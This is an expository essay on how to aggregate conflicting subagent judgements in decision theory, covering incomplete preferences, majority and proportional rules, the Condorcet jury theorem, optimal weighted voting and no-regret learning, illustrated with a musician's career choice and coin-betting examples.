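# Combining the Conflicting Judgements of Subagents: Majority Rule, Proportional Control, Vetoes and Incomplete Preferences

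## Preferences, beliefs and subagents

Decision theory is the study of how someone with certain beliefs and values ought to choose. Its standard models describe a person by one set of probabilities and one ranking of outcomes. Some economists and philosophers instead divide the person into subagents, each with its own beliefs or ranking, and look for an aggregation rule. This is a procedure that turns the subagents' judgements into a single choice, ranking or belief. The same subagents with the same opinions can bet all of a person's savings under one rule and none of them under another.

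The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose we add that the music job is with an orchestra in financial trouble. She has read the accounts, which point to bankruptcy, but she also knows that the city has rescued the orchestra twice before. Part of her expects it to fail and part expects a third rescue, which is a disagreement about facts that time would settle.

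Suppose she learns that a benefactor has guaranteed the orchestra's future. She may still be torn, because she wants both to make music and to have a secure, well-paid working life, and these desires rank the careers in opposite orders. More information about the orchestra won't resolve this conflict.

Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of conflict separately. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) contrast decisions under uncertainty, where the difficulty is not knowing the state of the world, with decisions on several criteria, where the facts are known but hard to weigh. Their example of the second is a gardener choosing what to plant based on taste, number of meals and price. They admit that the two are not sharply separate in practice, and a choice of career usually involves both.

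### Preferences, utilities and credences

A preference relation describes how a person compares options, two at a time. She weakly prefers A to B if she regards A as at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B if she weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and she is indifferent between them if she weakly prefers each to the other. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she also weakly prefers A to C. They are complete if, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other.

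The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Someone with intransitive preferences may willingly swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A, which leaves her with what she started with but a dollar poorer.

Completeness is harder to defend, and the case for it depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, as in the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists, then preferences are complete, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers, however, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have made that judgement. It is far from obvious, for instance, that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty.

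A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. At this stage the numbers show only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same ranking.

Lotteries give meaning to the distances between utilities. A lottery yields one of several outcomes, each with a known probability, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

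The outcomes of a career have no known probabilities, so the musician has to use her credences, the probabilities she herself gives to claims about the world. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, we can derive from them a unique probability function representing her beliefs and a utility function representing her desires.

An example with invented numbers shows how preferences and beliefs together determine her choice. Suppose the legal career has utility 60 for her, and the music career has utility 100 if the orchestra survives and 20 if it fails. If her credence in survival is p, the expected utility of music is 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p. Raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 increases this from 56 to 64, so she should join the orchestra instead of going into law.

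### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Why rank lotteries by expected utility at all? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered by deriving the practice from conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four, which in words are:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person weakly prefers at least one to the other.
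- **Transitivity:** if she weakly prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, she weakly prefers the first to the third.
- **Continuity:** if one lottery ranks between two others, she is indifferent between it and some probability mixture of those two.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, leaves their ranking unchanged.

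They proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function exists such that she always ranks lotteries by its expected value.

People often break the independence axiom, as in a case from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one ticket from a hundred. In the first choice, lottery 1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest, while lottery 2 pays $2,400 on every ticket. Many people choose lottery 2. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in both lotteries, and many of the same people now choose lottery 1. But in each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same amount in both lotteries, so under independence they should not affect which lottery someone prefers. There is still dispute over whether such people are irrational or the axiom is too strong.

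The theorem also leaves the zero point and unit of a utility function arbitrary. The holidays could have utilities 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 0.75 and 1. This makes no difference for one person, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but it can matter when there is more than one subagent. Suppose one subagent gives law 0 and music 1, and another gives law 1 and music 0. Their utilities add up to a tie. Multiplying the second subagent's utilities by four does not change its preferences, but law then wins by 4 to 1. A rule that adds utilities across subagents therefore needs an argument for its choice of units, and the four axioms do not supply one.

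### Indifference and preference gaps

With the orchestra's future secure, the woman in Raz's example prefers neither career to the other. Raising the lawyer's salary slightly tests whether she is indifferent between them. She certainly prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one, so if she had been indifferent between the original legal job and the music job, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid legal job to the music job. Many people in her position would still be undecided after the raise, which means they were not indifferent before it.

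She has a preference gap, which is a lack of preference that is not indifference, because slightly improving one option does not make her prefer it. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument, though a version for preferences goes back at least to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published one and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Preferences can be incomplete even when the stakes are low. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who cannot decide between bowling and a picnic and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is now slightly worse, but she need not feel bound to go bowling. They apply the same test to a choice between saving one's mother from a flood and one's father from an avalanche, where the government offers free grief counselling only to the relatives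 of flood victims. Counselling is better than none, but it hardly settles which parent to save.

No single utility function can represent a gap in preferences. It assigns each career a real number, so either one career has higher utility or the two are equal. If they were equal, any raise in one career's salary, however small, would make that career preferred.

There are other ways to read the test. Perhaps she does have a preference and cannot find it. Perhaps "better" is vague, so that it is indeterminate which career is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang holds that the options stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". The first reading is the most conservative, since it lets the person choosing treat her own values as one more uncertain fact and go on maximising expected utility. But then her calculation would normally favour one career even before the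 raise, and if it came out exactly even, the raise would break the tie. This reading therefore has difficulty explaining why she stays undecided both before and after the raise.

Observing a gap from outside is harder. Cailloux and Destercke report a proposal to count a person as having no preference when she will pay a small sum to postpone the choice, but somebody who only hoped to learn more in the meantime would pay too. They put more weight on experiments in which the answer depends on how the researcher asks. In one, subjects considered a full clean-up of a polluted beach at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of the 104 people asked to choose between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. This is good evidence that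 many people had no settled ranking, but weaker evidence of a gap in the sense above, because a person can give unstable answers without failing the small-improvement test.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed an "all-embracing and complete" system of preferences only "for the moment". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without that assumption. A person with gaps in her preferences still has at least one utility function that agrees with every preference she does have, although it also ranks pairs that she leaves unranked. The set of all such functions preserves the gaps, because for each pair she leaves unranked, some functions rank one option higher and some rank the other higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility suggests imagining each function as a "committee member", which turns one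 person's indecision into a disagreement among several parties.

### What a subagent is

A subagent here is a modelling device that represents part of a decision-maker as having its own beliefs, its own ranking of options, or both. A person may choose exactly as a committee would without having anything in her head that corresponds to the members. Whether people do have such parts is a question for psychology.

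The hypothesis that the orchestra will fail can be a subagent, which is certain that the hypothesis is true and has weight equal to the woman's credence in it. Her possible future selves can also be subagents. The self in a bankrupt orchestra and the self in a thriving one both have a stake in what she decides today, and it seems natural to weight each stake by how likely that self is to exist.

Other subagents differ over values. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, traces some preference gaps to people who find several conflicting utility functions reasonable, and each of those functions can serve as a subagent. Motives, such as the wish for security and the wish to make music, can also be subagents, and they are closest to how people ordinarily talk about being torn. They are also the least clear-cut case, because a motive may come with its own beliefs. For example,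 people who fear poverty tend to be pessimistic about the future.

### Epistemic standing and the two kinds of majority

Subagents that disagree about facts may deserve very different amounts of trust. The epistemic standing of a subagent's belief is how well the evidence and the subagent's track record support it. An example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin shows how standing differs from credence. A woman can bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and knows that they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better, but not which. Her credence that a given player will win should be 0.5 in each match, yet it seems sensible for her to bet only on the first.

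Gärdenfors and Sahlin's remedy was to grade probability estimates by reliability, set aside those below some threshold, and pick the act with the highest minimum expected utility across the remaining estimates. For the first match, only estimates near 0.5 remain. For the others, an estimate near 0 may also remain, which makes the bet look poor. Neither a single credence nor any rule based only on credences captures this difference.

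A majority can win by headcount even when it has little support. Suppose the woman considers five rival stories about the orchestra, exactly one of which she thinks is right. Three end in failure, through rising rents, an ageing audience or a strike, and she gives each a credence of 0.1. Two end in survival, through support from the city or a private donor, and she gives each 0.35. With one vote per story, failure wins by three to two, although she gives it a total credence of only 0.3. The result also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she merges the three failure stories into one, survival wins by two to one. Her total credence in failure stays the same however she groups the stories, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive stories add up.

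An epistemic majority can also be weak. The epistemic majority is the set of hypotheses that together hold more than half of an agent's credence, or the subagents that represent those hypotheses. If an agent has credence 0.51 in survival and 0.49 in failure, survival is the epistemic majority. An all-or-nothing rule, which gives the whole decision to the larger side, then gives survival as much control as it would at 0.99, even if the 0.01 that puts it above half rests on a hunch.

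The aggregation rules proposed for such cases fall broadly into three families. Under majority rules, the side with more votes or more credence decides the whole matter. Under proportional rules, each hypothesis controls a share of the resources equal to its credence. Under unanimity rules, a change goes ahead only if no subagent objects.

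## How a bare majority of belief takes the whole decision

A bet on a coin is about the simplest decision that the side with more credence can control entirely. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant imagines sitting with his eyes closed in front of a coin that has just landed. He has $100 and a credence of 0.6 that the coin shows heads. Someone who doesn't know the coin is biased offers him even odds on either side, for any stake up to $100. When he opens his eyes, he will see either heads or tails. Garrabrant treats these two possible selves as each having an interest in the bet, 60% for the one who sees heads and 40% for the one who sees tails, because those are the probabilities that each will exist.

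### Why the bettor stakes everything

Suppose he wants the highest expected wealth. If he puts x dollars on heads, he ends up with 100 + x after heads and 100 − x after tails. His expected wealth is 0.6(100 + x) + 0.4(100 − x), or 100 + 0.2x. Every dollar he stakes adds 20 cents to his expected wealth, so he should stake all $100. His expected wealth is then $120, compared with $100 if he doesn't bet. This bet leaves the heads-self with $200 and the tails-self with nothing.

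The expected value of a mixture of acts is a weighted average of the acts' own expected values, so it cannot exceed the expected value of the best act. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a reconstruction of Garrabrant's ideas, explains that someone who maximises expected utility never needs to mix, because she can always do at least as well by choosing the best single act.

There is a good case for the all-in bet. At even odds, a dollar staked on heads moves from the tails-self to the heads-self without loss. Garrabrant notes that it is worth 1.5 times as much there, since the heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist. If money does equal good in either self's hands, moving each dollar is an improvement. The expected value already includes the 40% chance of ruin: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120.

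Garrabrant accepts this arithmetic. He objects that we could see the tails-self as the rightful owner of 40% of the money, in which case the all-in bet seizes that share for the greater good. The heads-self cannot compensate the tails-self afterwards, because only one of them will ever exist.

The $120 is also an amount that neither self receives. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* compares two gamblers who start with $100 each. (Kelly betting is a rule for staking only part of one's money.) Alice buys a hundred one-dollar tickets, while Bob stakes everything on a single bet. Every bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, so both gamblers have expected wealth of $120. If Alice's tickets are independent, she will probably finish within about $10 of that figure. Bob will have either $200 or nothing, and Garrabrant is in Bob's position.

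Abram Demski, in *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility*, argues that such cases result from the utility function, not from maximising expected value. The bettor stakes everything only because he values each extra dollar as much as the last. If his utility were the square root of his wealth, he would stake about $38 and the tails-self would keep about $62.

Demski is right that expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to bet everything, and most people value their first hundred dollars more than their second. But Garrabrant deliberately sets diminishing returns aside. He and a defender of the all-in bet disagree about whether the tails-self has a claim to some of the money even when a dollar is worth the same to both selves. Someone who thinks that merely possible people have no such claims can comfortably accept the bet.

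Majority belief decides the bet in this example only because the odds are even. If a winning bet on tails paid a profit of two dollars for each dollar staked, every dollar on tails would gain 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 20 cents on average. The bettor would then put everything on tails, although his credence in tails is only 0.4. A bettor who maximises expected wealth still puts all his money on one side, but which side depends on the odds as well as his credences.

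### Where one agent ends and another begins

Garrabrant adds a second bettor, Kelly, who also has $100 and gives tails a credence of 0.9. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she bets $100 on tails and the first bettor bets $100 on heads, so their bets cancel. A third bettor, Marge, has $200. She knows little about coins, but she knows what the other two believe and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Her credence in tails is therefore the average of 0.4 and 0.9, which is 0.65, and she bets all $200 on tails.

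| | Money | Credence in tails | Bet | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $100 | 0.40 | $100 on heads | $200 | $0 |
| Kelly | $100 | 0.90 | $100 on tails | $0 | $200 |
| Garrabrant and Kelly together | $200 | 0.65 (average) | net $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Marge | $200 | 0.65 | $200 on tails | $0 | $400 |

Marge has the same money as the other two combined, and her belief is the average of theirs. Yet their net bet is zero and hers is $200, because each bettor's stake depends only on whether their credence is above or below one half. Kelly's credence in tails is 0.4 above one half and Garrabrant's credence in heads is only 0.1 above it, but each bets $100. Marge averages the credences before she bets, so Kelly's greater confidence outweighs Garrabrant's and she bets on tails. If all three bet in proportion to their credences instead, Marge's bet would equal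 the net bet of the other two.

Garrabrant has reason not to pool his money with Kelly, though a defender of the rule could argue that they should. By Marge's credence, betting their combined $200 on tails gives an expected wealth of $260, which is $60 more than the pair get by betting against each other. But Garrabrant doesn't share Marge's credence. He expects $120 from betting alone and only 0.4 × $200, or $80, from a half share in a pool that bets on tails. Kelly expects $180 either way. They disagree about whether to pool because they disagree about the coin.

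Admitting a member with relatively little money can reverse a group's whole bet. For example, a group with $100 and a credence of 0.6 in heads might consider admitting someone with $26 and a credence of 0.9 in tails. If they stay separate, their net bet is $74 on heads. If they merge and weight their beliefs by wealth, their joint credence in heads falls to just under 0.5 and they put all $126 on tails, although the newcomer brought only about a fifth of the money. Members who want to bet on heads therefore have a reason to keep her out, however well informed she is.

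Something similar can happen within one person. For the musician in the earlier example, joining the orchestra is better than practising law if her credence that the orchestra will survive is above 0.5. Suppose her credence is 0.6 and a friend's is 0.1. If she gives the friend's opinion more than one fifth of the weight, her credence drops below 0.5 and she goes into law. The part of her that longs to play therefore has a motive to dismiss the friend's opinion before considering how much he knows.

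Garrabrant suspects that much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw such boundaries, but he gives no examples. The arithmetic shows only that an all-or-nothing rule creates an incentive to fight over them. People might have other reasons to resist that incentive, such as wanting to be right about the coin.

### Splitting and merging hypotheses

The boundaries between hypotheses can matter as much as the boundaries between bettors. Mitchell, in *Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, describes three hypotheses with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable hypothesis classifies a new case as positive, and the other two classify it as negative. Someone who follows the most probable hypothesis will answer "positive" and have a 40% chance of being right, while someone who adds up the probabilities behind each answer will say "negative" and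 have a 60% chance. Mitchell adds that no other method with the same hypotheses and prior knowledge does better on average than this weighted vote.

Following the single most probable hypothesis also makes the decision depend on how finely a person divides her beliefs. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, on which she should kill the one, and 0.4 in a rival theory that forbids it. Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, she acts on the theory she finds most credible, so she kills the one. Then she learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Both still imply that she should kill the one, and her total credence that killing the one is permissible is still 0.6. But the rival theory, at 0.4,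 is now her favourite, so the rule requires her to refrain.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory, proposed a test to settle in advance which theories count as one. It merges two theories only if the person is certain that they will never give her different instructions. MacAskill and Ord answer with the case of Tracy, who is choosing between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is more equally distributed. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, but is unsure exactly how much more. She gives 98 versions of it a credence of 0.01 each, and utilitarianism 0.02. All 98 versions favour the more equal distribution, but they differ in a few rare cases, so the test keeps them apart and Tracy must follow utilitarianism against 98% of her credence.

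Adding up credence by act instead of by theory avoids both results. Under this rule, which MacAskill and Ord call My Favourite Option, Sophie chooses to kill the one both before and after her discovery, and Tracy chooses equality. But the rule does not help in the coin case, where Garrabrant, Kelly and Marge already add up their credences by outcome and their bets still depend on whether two people act separately or as one.

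My Favourite Option can also lead a person in a circle. MacAskill and Ord imagine Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three theories. They assign these values to four options:

| Theory | Her credence | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 | 33% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 34% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

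Ursula starts with A. She swaps it for B, which is better on theories 2 and 3, then B for C, which is better on theories 1 and 2, and then C for A′, which is better on theories 1 and 3. Each swap is an improvement on theories that together have about two thirds of her credence. Yet A′ is worse than A on all three theories. If she had weighted the values by her credences, A would have scored 3.00, B 2.68, C 2.32 and A′ 2.00, and she would have kept A.

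Gustafsson later turned against following the favourite theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that this rule sometimes prescribes a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person has any credence in. He finds the same problem with My Favourite Option.

### Fifty-one percent and ninety-nine percent

In the coin bet at even odds, an agent with credence p in heads who stakes $x on heads has an expected wealth of 100 + (2p − 1)x dollars. Whenever p exceeds one half, expected wealth rises with the stake, so the best stake is all $100 no matter how much higher p is.

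| Credence in heads | Stake on heads | Expected wealth | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $100 | $102 | 49% |
| 0.60 | $100 | $120 | 40% |
| 0.99 | $100 | $198 | 1% |

At 0.51, the bettor accepts a 49% chance of losing everything in return for an average gain of $2. Some people defend this. In the 2022 Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided that the second Earth doubled the value of the world. Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence". After ten rounds, there would be about a 1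 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing would exist.

*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* defends a more modest version. It argues that most donors should stake all the money they plan to give away on a 51% chance of doubling it, after tax, as long as losing would not do great harm to others. It exempts the largest donors and rejects Bankman-Fried's answer about the Earth, though the author admits to having no good alternative once the easy ways of avoiding the problem are ruled out. The defence is stronger for small donors because a charity with many supporters still has money when one of them loses, whereas nobody would be left to make up for the loss of the Earth.

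Letting a bare majority decide is harder to defend when one side has more at stake. MacAskill and Ord describe someone with credence 0.51 in a theory on which one act is permissible and the alternative slightly wrong. She has credence 0.49 in another theory, on which the first act is gravely wrong and the alternative permissible. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should choose the first act. If we score a slight wrong as −1 and a grave wrong as −100, that act has an expected score of −49, against −0.51 for the alternative. Maximising expected value would also give the whole decision to one side, in this case the one with less credence.

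As with the tennis matches, equal credences can rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose one bettor has watched a million flips of a coin, of which 510,000 landed heads, and another only thinks the coin looks slightly bent. Both may have a credence of 0.51 in heads, and both would stake all $100 on it. The first bettor would have to see tails outnumber heads by 20,000 in later flips before switching sides. A passing remark might lower the second bettor's credence to 0.49, and the whole $100 would move to tails.

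## Counting votes when some subagents are better informed

A vote shows which answer a subagent favours but not how much evidence it has. A well-known argument for counting votes anyway is that if each member of a group is even slightly more reliable than a coin toss, a large enough group will almost always find the right answer.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument in 1785. Karge sets out its assumptions in *Voting for Bins*. An odd number of people vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option. The votes are also independent, meaning that once we fix which option is correct, one person's vote carries no information about another's. It follows that the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and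 approaches 1.

Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 5 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
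| 60% | 60% | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A very large group can reliably reach the right decision by majority vote even if some voters are less accurate than others. Feld and Grofman, in *Accuracy of group decisions*, cite a proof that the voters' average accuracy only has to exceed one half. For example, if a quarter of the voters are right 90% of the time and the rest only 40%, the average is 52.5%, and the majority of a large enough group will still be right almost every time.

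The group may need to be very large. Karge gives a formula for how many voters guarantee a given success rate when we know only their average accuracy. With two options, guaranteeing a 90% success rate takes 150 voters if their average accuracy is 60%, and about 15,000 if it is 51%. Few people choosing a career could name that many independent considerations.

The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer. There is one to whether the orchestra will survive, but there may be none to whether the musician should care more about music or about security. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *13 theorems in search of truth*, say that this tradition presupposes a "true" ordering of the alternatives, by some standard such as justice or the public interest. Someone who doubts that there is any such standard for her own values has no reason to think that the option most of her desires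 favour is the correct one.

### Unreliable votes and shared evidence

In the bottom row of the table, voters are wrong more often than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 101 voters, it is wrong 98% of the time. Spelda, Stritecky and Symons (2023), in *No-Regret Learning Supports Voters' Competence*, worry that political deception can push voters below one half on heavily contested issues. The same can happen within a person. If her gloomy hunches about money are usually mistaken, counting more of them makes her more likely to go wrong.

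Shared evidence makes majority votes less accurate even when every voter is fairly reliable. Suppose the musician has five subagents, three of whom are right 60% of the time and two of whom are right 70% of the time. If all five have independent evidence, the majority is right 75% of the time. Now suppose the three weaker ones have all read the same accounts and always reach the same conclusion. Their votes always decide the outcome, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. If she counted their three votes as one, the majority of the resulting three votes would be right 74% of the time.

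Partial dependence also limits how accurate a majority can become as voters are added. Suppose the accounts are misleading for one orchestra in five. Each reader draws the right conclusion 70% of the time when the accounts are sound and 30% of the time when they are misleading. That makes each reader right 62% of the time overall, which satisfies Condorcet's condition on accuracy. But when the accounts are misleading, adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many readers there are.

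Lundberg (2017) notes that the theorem survives many kinds of dependence, such as when the average correlation between voters' evidence goes to zero as the group grows. Negative correlation can even help. But in the orchestra example, the correlation between any two readers stays the same however large the group gets.

### Optimal weights

If some subagents are better informed than others, the obvious remedy is to give them more votes. Bayes' rule determines how many.

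Suppose the musician initially thinks the orchestra is equally likely to survive or fail, so the odds of survival are 1 to 1. A subagent with accuracy p votes for survival with probability p if the orchestra will survive, and with probability 1 − p if it will fail. By Bayes' rule, a vote for survival therefore multiplies the odds of survival by p/(1 − p), and a vote for failure divides them by the same amount. If the votes are independent, she can update the odds for each subagent in turn, and should then pick whichever answer has odds above 1.

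Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the rule becomes a weighted vote. Each vote for survival adds the subagent's weight, log(p/(1 − p)), to the total, each vote for failure subtracts it, and she chooses survival if the total is positive. No other rule is right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes. A subagent with an accuracy of one half gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other side.

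Two pairs of researchers published this result in the early 1980s. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), considered people who share a goal but differ in how well they can identify the best way to reach it, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derived the same weights for the case where voters are independent and the prior odds are equal, then examined what happens when votes depend on one another.

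Consider one subagent that is right 90% of the time and four that are each right 60% of the time. Under simple majority, the group is right in two kinds of case:

- The expert is right, and so are at least two of the others: 0.9 × 0.8208 = 0.7387.
- The expert is wrong, and at least three of the others are right: 0.1 × 0.4752 = 0.0475.

The majority is right 78.6% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone, even though each of the four weaker subagents is better than chance. They correct the expert in about 5% of cases, but in about 16% they overrule it when it is right. This result does not contradict Condorcet, who assumed equal accuracy.

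With natural logarithms, the expert's optimal weight is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Each of the four others has a weight of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, for a total of 1.62. The expert therefore decides every question, and the group is right 90% of the time. Even when all four others disagree with the expert, the expert has a 64% chance of being right.

The best-informed subagent should not always decide. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when the best rule is simple majority, when it is to follow the expert, and when it is something in between. If four subagents are each right 60% of the time, simple majority is best when the fifth is right less than about 69% of the time. Between about 69% and 84%, the group should follow the fifth unless all the others disagree with it, and above that it should always follow the fifth. Six independent subagents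 at 60% who agree have a combined weight of 2.43, which is enough to overrule even the 90% expert.

Some subagents are more reliable when they predict one outcome than when they predict the other. Suppose that the part of the musician that fears poverty predicts failure for 95% of the orchestras that later fail, but also for 40% of those that survive. Its prediction of failure multiplies the odds of failure by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while its prediction of survival multiplies the odds of survival by 0.60/0.05, or 12. She should therefore give this part much more weight on the rare occasions when it predicts survival. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) show in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that a weighted vote is still optimal in such cases. The threshold for choosing one option over the other accounts for these biases, for unequal prior odds, and for one kind of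 error being worse than the other.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also describe how voters can make up for a rule that gives everyone one vote. In a committee of three, for example, two members might each be right two thirds of the time while the third is always right. If everyone votes honestly, the majority is right 8/9 of the time. But if one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel and the third member decides, so the committee is always right. This works only if the weaker members know that they are weaker.

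### When nobody knows the accuracies

Calculating the optimal weights requires knowing how accurate each voter is, an assumption that Berend and Sapir call "very restrictive" in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. Suppose the musician thinks there is an even chance that her supposed expert is right 90% of the time and an even chance that it is right only 60% of the time, like the others. For a single decision, she should treat it as right 75% of the time. Its weight is then log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and the other four can outvote it if they all agree.

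Trusting experts too much can be as harmful as ignoring them. If the supposed expert is right only 60% of the time, always following it gives 60% accuracy, whereas a simple majority of the five would be right 68% of the time. *Liquid Democracy* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) found that people give up their votes too readily. In one laboratory set-up, groups of 15 had three experts who were right 70% of the time, and everyone else was right between 50% and 70% of the time. In theory, only people below 53% should have handed their vote to an expert. Across the experiment, people delegated two to three times as often as they should have in theory, and their groups did worse than under simple majority voting.

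A person who faces similar questions repeatedly can learn the weights from results. The simplest method starts each subagent with a weight of 1, halves that weight after every error, and follows whichever side has more weight. If one of 101 subagents is always right and the other 100 are always wrong, the combined weight of the 100 drops below 1 after seven rounds, so they decide the first seven questions and none after that. If one subagent in a million were always right and the rest always wrong, the rest would decide only the first twenty. In the earlier group of five, where even the expert sometimes errs, the expert needs a lead of more than two errors to outweigh the others. This takes about seven rounds on average, though luck can make it much longer.

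This method also limits how many errors the group can make. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part reduces the total by at least a quarter. With N subagents, the total weight after M group errors is therefore at most N × (3/4)^M. If the best subagent has made m errors, it still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total, so M is at most about 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

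This guarantee allows the group to make more than twice as many errors as its best member. Spelda and colleagues warn that deceptive sources can exploit the alternative of following whichever subagent has the best record so far. Suppose A is wrong in every odd round and B in every even round, and the group follows A whenever their records are tied. The group follows A in the first round and is wrong. B then has the better record, so the group follows B in the second round and is wrong again. The records are now tied and the pattern repeats, so the group is wrong in every round, although each subagent is right half the time.

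Spelda and colleagues recommend meta-induction, a method developed by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. It weights every subagent by its past success and forecasts the weighted average of their predictions. In a standard version, each outcome is 0 or 1, and the error in a round is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A subagent whose total error so far is L has a weight of e^(−ηL), where η controls how quickly the weights respond. If there are N subagents and η is √(8 ln N / T), then over T rounds the group's total error exceeds that of the best subagent by at most √(T ln N / 2).

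The excess is called regret, and a method is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With five subagents, the bound on total regret is about 9 over 100 rounds, or 0.09 per round, and about 90 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.009 per round. The per-round bound falls to 0.05 after about 320 rounds. The bound holds however the outcomes arise, even if some sources are trying to deceive the group.

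Spelda and colleagues propose giving voters recommendations based on these weights, and they argue that this is more democratic than excluding unreliable politicians in advance. Likewise, the musician wouldn't need to silence her fear of poverty, because its weight would fall if its predictions kept failing. But the bound compares the group only with its best member. If every subagent is right 40% of the time, no-regret learning guarantees little more than 40%. It also needs many questions whose answers someone can check, and Spelda and colleagues accept that many policy questions are not like this. The musician will choose a career only a few times, so she would have to judge her subagents by their record on smaller questions.

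### Ranking sources by credibility

Someone who can't put a number on each source's accuracy may still be able to say which sources she trusts more. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann's model in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* (2003) needs only such a ranking. Each source orders possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, from most to least likely. The person combining the sources then ranks them by how much she trusts them, with ties allowed.

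For any two worlds, the highest-ranked sources with an opinion about that pair decide which is more likely. When sources of the same rank disagree, the model records a conflict and leaves the disagreement unresolved. It also records conflicts that follow from chains of inconsistent opinions.

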